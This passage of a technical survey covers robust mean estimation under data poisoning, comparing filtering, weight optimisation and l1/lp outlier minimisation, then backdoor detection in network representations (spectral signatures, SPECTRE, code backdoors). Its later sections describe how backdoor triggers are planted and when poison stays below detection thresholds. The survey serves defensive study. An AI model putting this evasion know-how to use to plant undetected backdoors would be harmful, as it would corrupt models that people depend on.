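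But these tests relied on extra clean data. Real data varies much more in some directions than in others, so its top eigenvectors may reflect ordinary content rather than outliers. The researchers corrected for this by rescaling the data with a covariance matrix from a separate clean sample, either another part of the novel or about 5,000 new photographs. Using more directions also doesn't always help. On the two-cluster data, Deshmukh and colleagues measured an error of 0.492 for entropy scoring, nearly four times that of the ordinary filter.

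### Gradient descent on the weights

A filter cannot restore a clean point after deleting it. In *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Gradient Descent*, Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2020) instead give every point a weight and repeatedly adjust the weights to minimize the weighted data's largest variance in any direction. The weights must add up to 1, and none may exceed 1/((1 − 2ε)n). This cap prevents the method from reducing the variance to zero by putting all the weight on one point. With ε = 20%, the cap is 1.67 times an equal share, so at least 60% of the points must keep some weight.

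Each step begins with the top eigenvector *u* of the weighted covariance matrix. The derivative of the variance along *u* with respect to the weight of point *i* is

(uᵀ(xᵢ − μ))² − (uᵀμ)²,

where μ is the weighted mean. The second term is the same for every point, so only the first matters, and it is the squared distance that the filter uses as its score. The step lowers each weight in proportion to this score. A projection then moves the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the constraints, which returns weight to points with low scores. A clean point that loses weight in one step can regain it later.

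Gradient descent can get stuck at a *stationary point*, where no small step improves the result even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. Cheng and colleagues prove that, in this problem, the weighted mean is close to the best possible at every stationary point, including approximate ones.

For data with a variance limit, a short calculation shows why. Imagine shifting the weights slightly towards the ideal ones, which are equal on all clean points and zero on the poison. The variance along *u* then changes at a rate equal to the clean points' average squared distance from the current mean, minus λ. At a stationary point this rate can't be negative, so

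λ ≤ clean variance along *u* + (mean shift along *u*)².

The squared mean shift is at most of order ε(λ + σ²). So if ε is small, λ can be only slightly larger than σ². As with the filter, a small λ means that the estimated mean is close to the true one.

The guaranteed running times are much worse than the filter's. The proven bound on the number of steps grows as n²d⁴, or as nd³/ε for a smoothed version of the objective. But Anderson and Phillips used only 15 steps in their experiments and got errors close to those of the best filters.

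### When the sample is small

The thresholds above make no allowance for the extra variance that clean data shows in a small sample. For *n* clean Gaussian points with true variance 1 in *d* dimensions, the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is close to

(1 + √(d/n))².

With n = d = 500, the expected largest eigenvalue is 4, above the usual threshold of 1 + 3τ log(1/τ), which is about 1.69 at τ = 10%. Clean data therefore fails the test, and the filter deletes clean points. Deleting them makes the problem worse because *n* falls. With 250 points left, the expected largest eigenvalue rises to 5.8.

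Anderson and Phillips measured the result on Gaussian data with 10% poison and n = d = 500. The plain average had an error of 2.47. Filtering raised the error to 13.49, and entropy scoring with the same threshold raised it to 20.81. A single clean point lies about √500 = 22.4 from the true mean, so entropy scoring did little better than picking one clean point at random, and it had probably deleted nearly all the data.

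Their corrected threshold is

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where *t* sets a safety margin. They use t = 10, which gives about 6.0 for n = d = 500. Clean Gaussian data exceeds this threshold with probability at most 3·exp(−t²/8), or about 1 in 90,000. With this one change, the error fell to 1.07 for the filter and 1.04 for entropy scoring. Those are about as good as possible, since the average of the 450 clean points would itself be off by about 1.05. Gradient descent on the weights, which has no such threshold, reached 1.08 without any correction. This supports the diagnosis that the threshold was at fault and not the scores.

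The old threshold is safe only if (1 + √(d/n))² stays below it. That requires about 11 points per dimension at τ = 10% and about 220 at τ = 1%, where the threshold is lower, so a defender who expects little poison needs a larger sample.

The higher threshold also lets the attacker shift the mean further. With ε = 10%, the central inequality allows a shift of 0.82 when the largest variance is 6.0, compared with 0.43 when it is 1.69. In a sample this small, however, both shifts are less than the ordinary sampling error of 1.05.

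Both formulas assume that the clean data has variance 1 in every direction. When the scale is unknown, Anderson and Phillips first divide the data by an estimate of its typical standard deviation. They tried a robust estimate, but it was often too low with difficult kinds of poison, so clean data failed the test and the filters kept deleting it. They settled on the ordinary, non-robust estimate, which poison tends to inflate. Too high an estimate raises the effective threshold and lets more poison through, but it does not make the filter delete clean data.

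## Counting outliers with l0, l1 and lp minimisation

Iterative filtering removes points until the largest variance is low enough, and it can remove more than necessary. Liu and colleagues turned the task into a single optimisation problem of discarding as few points as possible so that the rest meet the variance limit. They borrowed the approach from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs signals from unusually few measurements.

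### The sparsest explanation

A system with fewer equations than unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions. But many real signals are *sparse*, meaning most of their entries are zero. For these signals, the solution with the fewest non-zero entries is often the right one. Candès, Wakin and Boyd (2007), in *Enhancing Sparsity by Reweighted ℓ1 Minimization*, describe searching for this solution as looking for the simplest explanation that fits the data.

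The *l0 norm* of a vector *z*, written ‖z‖₀, is the number of non-zero entries in *z*. Minimising it generally means searching through combinations of entries, which takes far too long for large problems. The usual substitute is the *l1 norm*, the sum of the entries' absolute values. This makes the problem convex, so an algorithm that keeps improving its solution cannot get stuck at a poor one, and standard software can solve the problem quickly.

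*Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) uses the l1 norm to correct corrupted messages. A sender encodes a message *f* as a longer list of numbers, *Af*, using a matrix *A* that the receiver also knows. Some numbers arrive wrong, so the receiver gets *y = Af + e*, where the error vector *e* is zero except at the corrupted positions. The simplest code repeats a number. If (5, 5, 9, 5, 5) arrives, the explanation with the fewest errors is that the sender sent 5 and one copy was corrupted. Minimising the l1 norm of the error, which is the sum of absolute errors, gives the median, which is also 5.

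They proved that l1 minimisation recovers the message exactly if *A* meets certain conditions and few enough numbers are wrong. For random codes four times as long as the message, the theorem covers errors in at most 0.036% of the numbers. In simulations, l1 minimisation recovered the message exactly with up to about 34% of the numbers wrong.

The substitution can also fail. Candès and colleagues give the example of two equations in three unknowns:

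2z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1
z₁ + z₂ + 2z₃ = 1

The sparsest solution is (0, 1, 0), which has an l1 norm of 1. The solution (1/3, 0, 1/3) has two non-zero entries but an l1 norm of only 2/3, so it ranks ahead of the sparsest solution under l1 minimisation. This happens because the l1 norm depends on the size of the entries, while the l0 norm only counts how many are non-zero.

### The outlier indicator vector

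In mean estimation, the clean points are scattered around their mean, so no choice of centre makes most of the errors exactly zero, unlike in the repeated message example. Liu and colleagues therefore gave every data point a number hᵢ between 0 and 1, where 0 keeps the point and 1 discards it. The list *h* of these numbers, called the *outlier indicator vector*, should be sparse because most of the data is clean.

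If the data points are x₁, …, xₙ and *m* is a candidate for the mean, the l0 programme is:

minimise ‖h‖₀ over *h* and *m*,
subject to 0 ≤ hᵢ ≤ 1 for every *i*, and
λmax( Σᵢ (1 − hᵢ)(xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ ) ≤ c²σ²n.

Here λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The last line requires that, in every direction, the sum of the kept points' squared distances from *m*, divided by *n*, is at most c²σ². The constant c² is slightly above 1 to leave room for sampling error. Later experiments used 1.21, down from the 2020 minimum of 1.5.

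The l0 programme is Bob's search for a large subset with low variance, except that Bob had to know how many points to keep. The programme finds the largest subset that satisfies the cap, so ε doesn't appear in it.

A short proof shows that the answer is accurate. Discarding exactly the true outliers satisfies the cap with high probability, so the best solution discards at most (ε + α)n points, where α is the sampling slack. The kept points and the inliers are both large subsets with limited variance, so their means must be close. Deshmukh and colleagues improved the constants in 2021. With c² = 1.21 and negligible slack, their theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.33σ when ε is 1%, compared with 0.77σ from the 2020 bound. It also covers any ε below one half, up from one third in the earlier proof. A defender does not need the best solution, because the bound applies to any *h* that satisfies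 the cap and discards few enough points.

As with the filter's stopping rule, the argument doesn't require *h* to mark the right points. If the clean variance is σ² and 1% of the data is poison, all of it 4.7σ from the clean mean in one direction, the whole dataset already satisfies a cap of 1.21σ². The sparsest solution then sets every hᵢ to 0 and keeps all the poison.

### Replacing the count with a sum

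The l0 programme is as hard to solve as Bob's original search. Deshmukh and colleagues' *lp relaxation* keeps the constraints but replaces the count with the sum of hᵢᵖ, for some *p* between 0 and 1. At *p* = 1 this is the sum of the entries of *h*, and as *p* approaches 0 it approaches the count.

The error bound still holds when this sum replaces the count. Marking the true outliers with 1 and everything else with 0 gives a sum of at most (ε + α)n for every *p*, so the minimum can't be larger. Because hᵢ is at most hᵢᵖ, the total weight removed is also at most (ε + α)n, and the overlap argument also works for weighted points.

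This proof uses almost nothing from compressed sensing. Candes and Tao showed that the l1 solution is exactly the sparse error vector if every small group of columns in a matrix derived from the known matrix *A* nearly preserves lengths. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that such analyses rely on a linear model, which mean estimation lacks, so the results don't transfer in any obvious way. Mean estimation has no known matrix to impose conditions on, and many different vectors *h* can satisfy the variance cap.

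Candes and Tao's theorem guarantees that every corrupted number can be identified, because recovering *e* exactly shows which entries are non-zero. The theorems for the lp relaxation guarantee only that the weighted mean is close to the true mean. Deshmukh and colleagues observed that the solutions are sparse in practice, but left proving this to future work.

### Packing points under a cap

At p = 1, with *m* held fixed, the problem has a simple form. Let wᵢ = 1 − hᵢ be the weight that point *i* keeps. The sum of the hᵢ is *n* minus the sum of the wᵢ, so minimising the first is the same as maximising the second:

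maximise Σᵢ wᵢ
subject to 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 and λmax( Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ ) ≤ c²σ²n.

This is a *packing semidefinite programme*. "Semidefinite" refers to the constraint that a matrix have no negative eigenvalues. "Packing" describes the task, which is to fit in as much weight as possible when each point uses up some of a limited allowance of variance in every direction.

If all the variation lay along one line, the solution would be easy to find by hand. Discarding the farthest point reduces the variance most per unit of weight removed, so the programme would discard points in order, starting with the farthest, until the rest met the variance limit. It might remove only part of the last point's weight.

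With many directions, the same trade-off produces something close to the entropy scores of Dong and colleagues. Convex optimisation theory shows that, at the solution, each point has a score, which is a weighted sum of its squared distances from *m* along several directions. The programme keeps points that score below 1 and discards those that score above 1, while points at exactly 1 can keep part of their weight. Directions in which the cap is not reached have zero weight in the sum. Entropy scoring sets the weights on directions by a formula, whereas here the optimisation determines them.

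The two-cluster data from the last section, with 20% poison at (√50, ±√50, 0, …, 0), shows how this works. Suppose the sample is very large, *m* is at the true mean and the cap is 1.21. If the poison keeps a total weight *w*, as a share of the dataset, then the variance in any direction within the plane of the first two axes is

0.8 + 50w.

This reaches 1.21 when *w* is 0.0082, so the poison's weight falls from 20% of the data to about 0.8%. Every poisoned example has a score of 1, and a clean point would have to lie 10 units out in that plane to score the same, so the programme keeps nearly all the clean data. The mean shift falls from 1.41 to 0.07.

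The remaining 0.8% fills the gap between the clean variance and the cap. If the programme spreads it evenly, each poisoned example has an hᵢ of about 0.96. An additional rule that drops every point with hᵢ above a threshold *τ*, such as 0.6, then removes all the poison.

### Values of p below 1

When *p* is below 1, the lp penalty is larger for a removal spread over several points than for the same removal concentrated on one. At *p* = 0.5, the penalty is 1 for discarding one point completely and 2 × √0.5 ≈ 1.41 for half-discarding two points. The l1 penalty is 1 in both cases. Setting *p* below 1 therefore pushes the entries of *h* towards 0 or 1, but the problem is no longer convex.

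Candès and colleagues handle objectives of this kind by *reweighting*. They solve the l1 problem, then solve it again with a weight on each entry, giving high weights to entries that were small in the first solution and low weights to those that were large. In the example with three unknowns, weights of 3, 1 and 3 raise the l1 norm of the wrong solution from 2/3 to 2 and leave that of the right solution at 1.

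To apply this to hᵢᵖ, the algorithm replaces the curve with its tangent at the current solution. At p = 0.5, the tangent has a slope of 5 at hᵢ = 0.01 and 0.56 at hᵢ = 0.81. The same increase in *h* therefore adds nine times as much to the penalty for a point the algorithm has barely begun to discard as for one it has mostly discarded. Each round of reweighting is again a packing problem. Deshmukh and colleagues got better results from a version that replaces the curve with a parabola, although its running time is worse. They ran fewer than ten rounds.

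In a test by Candès and colleagues on a signal with 130 non-zero entries out of 512, plain l1 minimisation wrongly gave non-zero values to 141 entries, but two rounds of reweighting recovered the signal perfectly. However, the objective is not convex, so reweighting may find only a local minimum. Candès and colleagues warn of this and suggest starting from the l1 solution.

For poisoned data, the global minimum can be a bad outcome for the defender. Suppose the two-cluster dataset has 1,000 points, 200 of them poisoned, and the calculation above still holds. The cap allows a total poison weight of 8.2 points. The l0 and p = 0.5 objectives are smallest when eight poisoned examples keep their full weight and the others lose nearly all of theirs. Those eight would have hᵢ = 0, exactly like clean data, so no threshold could remove them. The parabola version gives identical points the same hᵢ,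 so all 200 stay at about 0.96 and the threshold removes them.

### Alternating between h and the mean

So far *m* has been fixed, but the defender has to find it as well. The practical algorithm alternates between the two unknowns:

1. Start with *m* at the median of each coordinate.
2. Hold *m* fixed and solve for *h*.
3. Hold *h* fixed and set *m* to the weighted average of the points, with weights 1 − hᵢ, leaving out any point whose hᵢ exceeds *τ*.
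4. Repeat from step 2.

The cap is fixed in the 2020 version. Liu and colleagues proved that the number of discarded points never rises between rounds and that the algorithm stops within *n* rounds, but they did not prove that its final estimate is good. If the estimated centre is wrong, clean points look too spread out, because their average squared distance from it is their variance plus the squared distance between it and their mean. The fixed cap can then force the algorithm to discard clean points.

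The later version raises the cap to (c² + r²)σ², where rσ is an upper limit on the distance between *m* and the mean of the inliers. *r* starts at 3√d + 2c, because the coordinate-wise median can be wrong by up to 3σ in every coordinate. Each round multiplies *r* by a factor γ and adds a constant β, both of which depend on an assumed upper bound on ε. In 768 dimensions, a common length for a neural network's internal vectors, with an upper bound of 10% on ε and no threshold, *r* is 85, 33, 13, 5.7, 2.9 and 1.9 over six rounds. In the last round, the cap is still about 4.9σ², four times that of the ideal programme.

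### How much poison the algorithm tolerates

The ideal programmes have a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible. The algorithm's guarantee requires γ to be below 1, so that *r* shrinks each round. Without a threshold, this means ε must be below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29.

A threshold lowers the limit. The entries of *h* add up to at most (ε + α)n, so as many as (ε + α)n/τ points can exceed *τ*, and some of them may be clean. At ε = 20% and τ = 0.6, the algorithm could throw away a third of the data. The general formula for the limit is

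f(τ) = (3τ + τ² − √(τ⁴ + 2τ³ + 5τ²)) / (2 + 2τ),

which gives 0.195 at τ = 0.6. Deshmukh and colleagues used this threshold for their two-cluster experiments and tested 10% and 20% of poison, so the guarantee does not cover the 20% case. There γ is about 1.04, and the limit on the error grows with each round. A threshold of 0.625 would have been just high enough.

The authors present it as an advantage that the algorithm doesn't need to know the exact value of ε. It does need an upper bound on ε, which they say can be set arbitrarily close to the breakdown point. However, their theorem gives a weaker guarantee when the bound is set well above the true ε. The table assumes 768 dimensions, c² = 1.21, no threshold, negligible slack and a true ε of 1%.

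| Upper bound on ε given to the algorithm | Rounds | Guaranteed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 0.46σ |
| 10% | 6 | 0.57σ |
| 25% | 23 | 1.4σ |
| 28% | about 73 | 3.9σ |

A bound of 10% costs little. At 28%, the guaranteed error is more than eight times as large as with the exact value.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation via Outlier-Sparsity Minimization*, a conference paper by Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli, sets the upper bound on the outlier fraction ε to 161/160 of its true value in the two-cluster experiments. The algorithm was therefore given a nearly exact value of ε in the tests meant to show its strengths.

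### Knowing ε or knowing σ

Other estimators also work without ε. The filter for data with only a variance limit, described in the last section, never uses it. Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar (2022), in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level*, show how to use any robust estimator with a known error bound without knowing ε. The defender runs the estimator several times, assuming a smaller ε each time. Every run that assumes at least the true ε gives an estimate within its error bound, so these estimates must be consistent with one another. The defender picks the smallest assumed ε whose estimate is consistent with those from all larger values. The error is at most three times the bound for the true ε, apart from a small loss due to the spacing of the assumed values.

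This works only if the defender knows σ, which sets the size of the error bounds. Jain and colleagues also prove that no estimator can work if both σ and ε, the poisoned fraction, are unknown, because a tenth of the data that lies far from the rest could then be either genuine or poison among clean points that have no spread. The same ambiguity causes the σ√ε limit.

Without ε, the lp programme therefore needs σ, and the two-cluster example shows how sensitive the result is to the value used. If the defender's value for σ² is twice the true one, the cap doubles to 2.42 and the poison keeps 3.2% of the total weight instead of 0.8%. If the value is ten times the true one, the entire dataset satisfies the cap and the programme discards nothing. If the value is half the true one, the cap falls to 0.605, below the 0.8 that the clean data contributes in every direction, so the programme has to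 discard all the poison and at least a fifth of the clean data.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, instead fix the amount of weight to remove, at slightly more than the share of outliers, and minimise the largest variance in any direction of the remaining data. Their methods need an upper bound on ε, which must be below one third, but do not need to know σ. Each step requires only one top eigenvector, which takes much less computation than solving a semidefinite programme. If the clean data has the same variance in every direction, the error also shrinks automatically when the data has lighter tails. For a general unknown covariance matrix, the error is again of order σ√ε.

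A defender against poisoning may find ε easier to bound than σ. Someone who knows where the data came from can often say how much of it an outsider could have supplied, but defenders usually have to estimate σ from the poisoned data.

### How many points the theorems require

In 768 dimensions, with a slack of 5%, the 2020 theorem requires about 5 billion data points for a success probability of 95%. The 2021 theorems have better error constants but require even more data. Their sample size is

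n = e·d·log(d/δ) / (αδ²c′),

where 4δ is the permitted probability of failure, e is 2.718 and c′ depends on the cap. At c² = 1.21, c′ is only 0.025, and the requirement is about 118 billion points. At c² = 1.5 it is about 18 billion.

Much of this comes from the δ² in the denominator. If the defender accepts a success probability of 80%, the requirement at c² = 1.21 falls from 118 billion to about 6 billion. These numbers, too, probably reflect the method of proof, but the theorems still don't cover the datasets in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments, which had between 100 and 100,000 points. They acknowledge that these datasets are smaller than the theorems require, so they tuned the settings of every method to get the lowest possible error.

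### The authors' experiments

On the two-cluster data, with 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, both versions of the new algorithm did much better than the alternatives. Deshmukh and colleagues report the errors below as distances from the average of the clean points.

| Method | 10% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| lp with p = 0.5 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| l1 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Minimising the largest variance, with ε known | 0.064 | 0.084 |
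| Iterative filtering | 0.124 | 0.131 |
| Entropy scoring | 0.429 | 0.492 |

The researchers used information that a real defender would lack. They gave all the methods a value of σ measured on the clean points alone. In this experiment they also set the starting value of *r* to the actual distance between the coordinate-wise median and the true mean.

That distance was unusually small because of how they built the poison. Both clusters have a 0 in each of the last 98 coordinates, where the true mean is also 0. In each of these coordinates, 200 of the 1,000 values are therefore 0, which makes the median exactly right. The starting point was off by only about 0.3 as a result, whereas the theoretical starting value of *r* is 32. Under the published stopping rule, a run that started this close would end after one round. If the same two clusters had pointed in random directions, the median would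 have been off by roughly 2.

Two other synthetic tests don't depend on this coincidence. Liu and colleagues mixed points whose coordinates were all positive with Gaussian points shifted by random amounts. With 800 points in 400 dimensions and 30% outliers, the errors were 0.019 for p = 0.5, 0.028 for l1 and 0.47 for iterative filtering. Deshmukh and colleagues also tried heavy-tailed clean data in 1,000 dimensions, with all the poison at a single point. This time they used the theoretical starting value of *r*, though σ still came from the clean data. With 100,000 points and 10% poison, l1 and iterative filtering had nearly equal errors, 0.0161 and 0.0164. At 20% poison, the error rose only slightly for l1, to 0.019, but reached 0.085 for the filter. With only 10,000 points, the gap at 20% poison was wider, with errors of 0.026 for l1 and 0.30 for the filter.

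The researchers also estimated the average of 100 photographs of faces. In the 2020 test, the outliers were 40 other photographs, in which people had turned their heads or were smiling and upside down. The plain average was 667 units from the average of the 100 faces alone, or about 20 units of brightness per pixel. Iterative filtering reduced this error to 228, l1 minimisation to 73 and *p* = 0.5 to 18. In the later test, the outliers were 15 pictures of cats and dogs, and the images were smaller. The error was 141 for the plain average, 63 for the filter, 46 for *p* = 0.5 and 38 for l1, so a lower *p* did not always reduce the error.

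These figures measure the error in the mean, not the share of outliers found. Liu and colleagues also show one solution for *h*, from two-cluster data with 200 points and 10% poison. They report that both l1 and p = 0.5 separated the inliers very effectively, and that the p = 0.5 solution was sparser.

### An independent comparison

Anderson and Phillips tested the l1 version on Gaussian data with 10% poison in 500 dimensions, using both its usual cap and the one corrected for small samples. The table gives averages over five runs, and its last row is the error to expect from averaging only the clean points.

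| Method | Error, 500 points | Seconds, 500 points | Error, 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | under 0.001 | 2.74 |
| l1, usual cap | 1.62 | 1,077 | 5.62 |
| l1, corrected cap | 1.17 | 1,183 | 1.67 |
| Iterative filtering, corrected | 1.07 | 0.2 | 1.69 |
| Entropy scoring, corrected | 1.04 | 0.7 | 1.70 |
| Clean points only (expected) | 1.05 | | 1.67 |

Here l1 was slightly less accurate than the other methods with 500 points and equally accurate with 200. By contrast, Deshmukh and colleagues had found it ten times as accurate as iterative filtering and nearly forty times as accurate as entropy scoring.

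Much of the disagreement comes from how the two groups measure error. Deshmukh and colleagues measure the distance to the average of the clean points, so a method that removed exactly the poison would score 0. Anderson and Phillips measure the distance to the true mean, which includes the clean points' sampling error that no method can remove. In the two-cluster experiment with 20% poison, this sampling error is about √(100/800) = 0.35. If it is unrelated to the error that each method adds, the distances to the true mean would be about 0.354 for l1 and 0.377 for iterative filtering, and the tenfold difference would shrink to about 7%.

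The distance to the true mean is the better measure for someone who wants the mean of the underlying distribution, and by that standard the simpler methods are nearly as good. The distance to the clean average better reflects how well a method separated clean points from poisoned ones, although a method can also score well by keeping poisoned points whose effects cancel out.

The experiments also differ in other ways. As far as their description shows, Anderson and Phillips used no threshold on *h*. Their corrected cap is about 6, so some poison can keep its weight. They also ran entropy scoring with the corrected threshold.

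With the usual cap, l1 failed less badly than the other two methods did without their corrections. With 500 points, its error was 1.62, while theirs were both above 13. This is probably because the l1 constraint divides by the original number of points, so discarding a point can only bring the data closer to meeting the cap. A filter divides by the number of points that remain, which allows the runaway deletions described in the last section.

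The main obstacle is running time. With 500 points, l1 took nearly 20 minutes on a laptop, over 1,600 times as long as entropy scoring. In theory, specialised solvers for packing problems need time roughly proportional to the size of the dataset, *nd*. The 2020 paper's estimate also includes a factor of one over the sixth power of the precision, which is a million for a precision of 10%. Deshmukh and colleagues later proved that a fixed, moderate precision is enough. Anderson and Phillips used a general-purpose solver, so their timings depend on the available software as much as on the method. They left l1 out of their other experiments, including those on vectors from language and image models, because it was too slow.

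## Filtering by a network's internal representations

The estimators described so far take vectors as input. A defender with images or program code has to turn each example into a vector first, and whether the poisoned examples stand out can depend on how this is done.

### Why raw pixels and text are not enough

A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number lies between 0 and 1 and the trigger alters one pixel. It then changes three numbers and moves the image by at most √3, or about 1.7. If 250 images in a class of 5,250 carry the trigger, it adds at most 0.14 to the variance in any direction. Ordinary differences in lighting add far more. If the average brightness of the clean images has a standard deviation of 0.1, the variance along the direction of overall brightness is 3,072 × 0.1², or about 31. The top eigenvector of the raw pixels would therefore reflect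 lighting, not the trigger.

Poisoned text is no easier to spot. In program code, the trigger can be a renamed variable or an extra line that never affects the result. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which people found only 4.45% of the poisoned code.

Defenders therefore look for poisoned examples in a neural network's *representations*, the vectors it computes internally for its inputs. Training strengthens whatever helps the network predict the label, and a trigger that usually appears with the same label predicts it very well. As a result, the later layers can represent poisoned examples very differently from clean ones, even if the trigger is a single pixel.

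*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) tested a filter on raw pixels and on an image classifier's internal representations. The filter could not detect the poison in the pixels, but it worked on the representations from many of the later layers. Simpler measures failed even on the representations. For example, the lengths of the clean and poisoned vectors overlapped substantially.

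### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues use the name *spectral signature* for the trace that a backdoor leaves in the covariance matrix of the representations. Their defence works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all the examples with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Compute the top singular vector *v* of these centred representations, which is the same as the top eigenvector of their covariance matrix.
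4. Score each example by its squared distance from the mean along *v*.
5. Remove the highest scorers from each label, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

This method scores examples the same way as iterative filtering, but it removes a fixed number from each class in a single pass, rather than stopping when the variance falls below a threshold. It therefore removes examples from clean classes too. With ten classes of 5,000 images and up to 500 poisoned images expected, it discards 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean.

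### How far apart the groups must be

Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned. Tran and colleagues call the clean and poisoned examples *ε-spectrally separable* if there is a cut-off *t* for which, along the top eigenvector *v*,

- fewer than a share ε of the clean examples lie farther than *t* from the class mean, and
- fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples lie closer than *t*.

Discarding every example beyond *t* then removes nearly all the poisoned ones. In a class of 5,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, this would leave at most 12 poisoned examples and discard fewer than 240 clean ones.

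The paper's main lemma assumes that both groups have variance at most σ² in every direction. The groups are then separable if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, which puts the means about 2.45σ/√ε apart. At this distance, the gap between the means adds almost 6σ² to the variance, while the spread within the groups adds at most σ², so *v* must point mostly along the line between the means. Within each group, at most a share ε of the points can lie farther than σ/√ε from the group's mean along *v*, so two groups whose means are more than about 2σ/√ε apart in that direction hardly overlap.

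The required distance is about two and a half times the attacker's allowance of σ/√ε. At ε = 1%, it is 24.5σ, compared with an allowance of 10σ. The lemma gives no guarantee against poison closer than the required distance.

Unlike the theorems about the mean, this lemma concerns which examples are poisoned, but it makes assumptions about the attacker. The poisoned examples must form a compact group whose mean is far from the clean mean. Two poisoned clusters on opposite sides of the clean mean would not qualify, because their combined mean would coincide with it.

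### Results on small images

Tran and colleagues tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They marked images from one class with a pixel or a small shape, labelled them as another class and added 250 or 500 to the training set. The table shows some of the results, where "success" is the share of marked test images that the network puts in the class the attacker chose. The last column gives the same figure for a network trained without poisoned images.

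| Target class | Poisoned images | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Dog | 250 | 89.8% | 7 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |

In all 36 runs with this type of network, the attack's success rate after filtering was at most 1.5 percentage points above the clean network's. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, so losing the clean images did little harm.

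In the first row, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but these were too few to teach the new network the backdoor. It missed the most poisoned images where the attack was weakest. In the runs with 250 poisoned images where the attack's success rate was above 95%, it missed at most one.

The published measurements also allow a rough comparison with the lemma. When Tran and colleagues added planes labelled as birds, the mean of the bird class moved by 6.2 units. The clean birds had a standard deviation of about 16.9 along their widest direction, if the published singular values are those of the centred representations. The poisoned images made up one eleventh of the class (500 of 5,500), so their mean was 11 × 6.2 = 68 units from the clean mean, or 4.0σ. For cars labelled as cats, the same calculation gives 5.6σ. At this contamination fraction, the lemma requires 8.1σ and the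 allowance is 3.3σ. Both attacks fall between these two values, where the lemma gives no guarantee, but Tran and colleagues still saw a clear separation in the scores.

### Looking within one class

Much of the method's power comes from treating each class separately. The 250 poisoned images are 0.5% of the training set, but they all have the same label, so they make up 4.8% of that class. For the same σ, this cuts the distance the lemma requires from 35σ to 11σ. Within a class, σ is also likely to be smaller, because differences between classes no longer contribute to the variance.

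Tran and colleagues tested whether a more varied class would hide the poison by merging cats and dogs into a "pets" class and adding poisoned images of cars to it. The filter removed every poisoned image in all eight runs.

Dividing the data by class can also backfire, since poison that is rare overall may make up most of a small class. The method needs class labels, which many datasets for large models lack.

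### Whitening the data first

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found a range in which the attack works but its spectral signature is too weak for the filter to detect. With 125 poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, a one-pixel backdoor succeeded 63% of the time. Between 64 and 256 poisoned images, Tran and colleagues' filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the retrained network was more vulnerable than one trained with no defence.

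This happens because clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose their variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and that 5% of the class is poison, placed 6 units from the clean mean along the second. That distance is six standard deviations, but the poison raises the variance in that direction only to about 2.7. The top eigenvector still points along the first direction, where the poisoned examples do not stand out from the clean ones.

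The remedy is *whitening*, or rescaling the data so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. Dong and colleagues needed a separate clean sample to do this in their tests of entropy scoring. SPECTRE instead estimates the clean mean and covariance from the poisoned data, using the 2017 filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues. It then computes entropy scores, which combine several directions, and removes 1.5 times as many examples as are expected to be poisoned.

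A robust estimate of the covariance takes far more data than a robust estimate of the mean, on the order of d²/ε² points. The representations had 4,096 dimensions, so at ε = 5% the estimate requires almost 7 billion points, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, but each class had only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the data onto its top *k* singular directions. The projection may lose the direction that separates the poison if *k* is too small, and the covariance estimate becomes unreliable if *k* is too large. In one of their tests, k = 60 failed completely. They give a procedure for choosing *k*, but even k = 20 would require about 160,000 points by the same formula, so the theorem does not cover the experiments.

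They also tested attacks that use two or three different marks, which spread the poison over several directions. The table shows how many poisoned images remained after filtering with different scores, all computed on whitened data.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Left by plain distance | Left by entropy score (κ = 4) | Left by top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two marks | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
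| Three marks | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The entropy score matched or beat the others in every case, but it missed 30 of the 250 images with two marks. Hayase and colleagues report that SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely whenever one of their benchmark attacks succeeded.

### Why ordinary whitening fails

It would be much simpler to whiten with the ordinary covariance matrix of the whole class. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, explain why this fails. The ordinary covariance includes the variance that the poison adds, so dividing by it erases the signal. The example above shows the effect:

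| | Variance in the wide direction | Variance in the poisoned direction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 100 | 1 |
| Whole class | 95 | 2.7 |
| Whole class, whitened with the clean covariance | 0.95 | 2.7 |
| Whole class, whitened with its own covariance | 1 | 1 |

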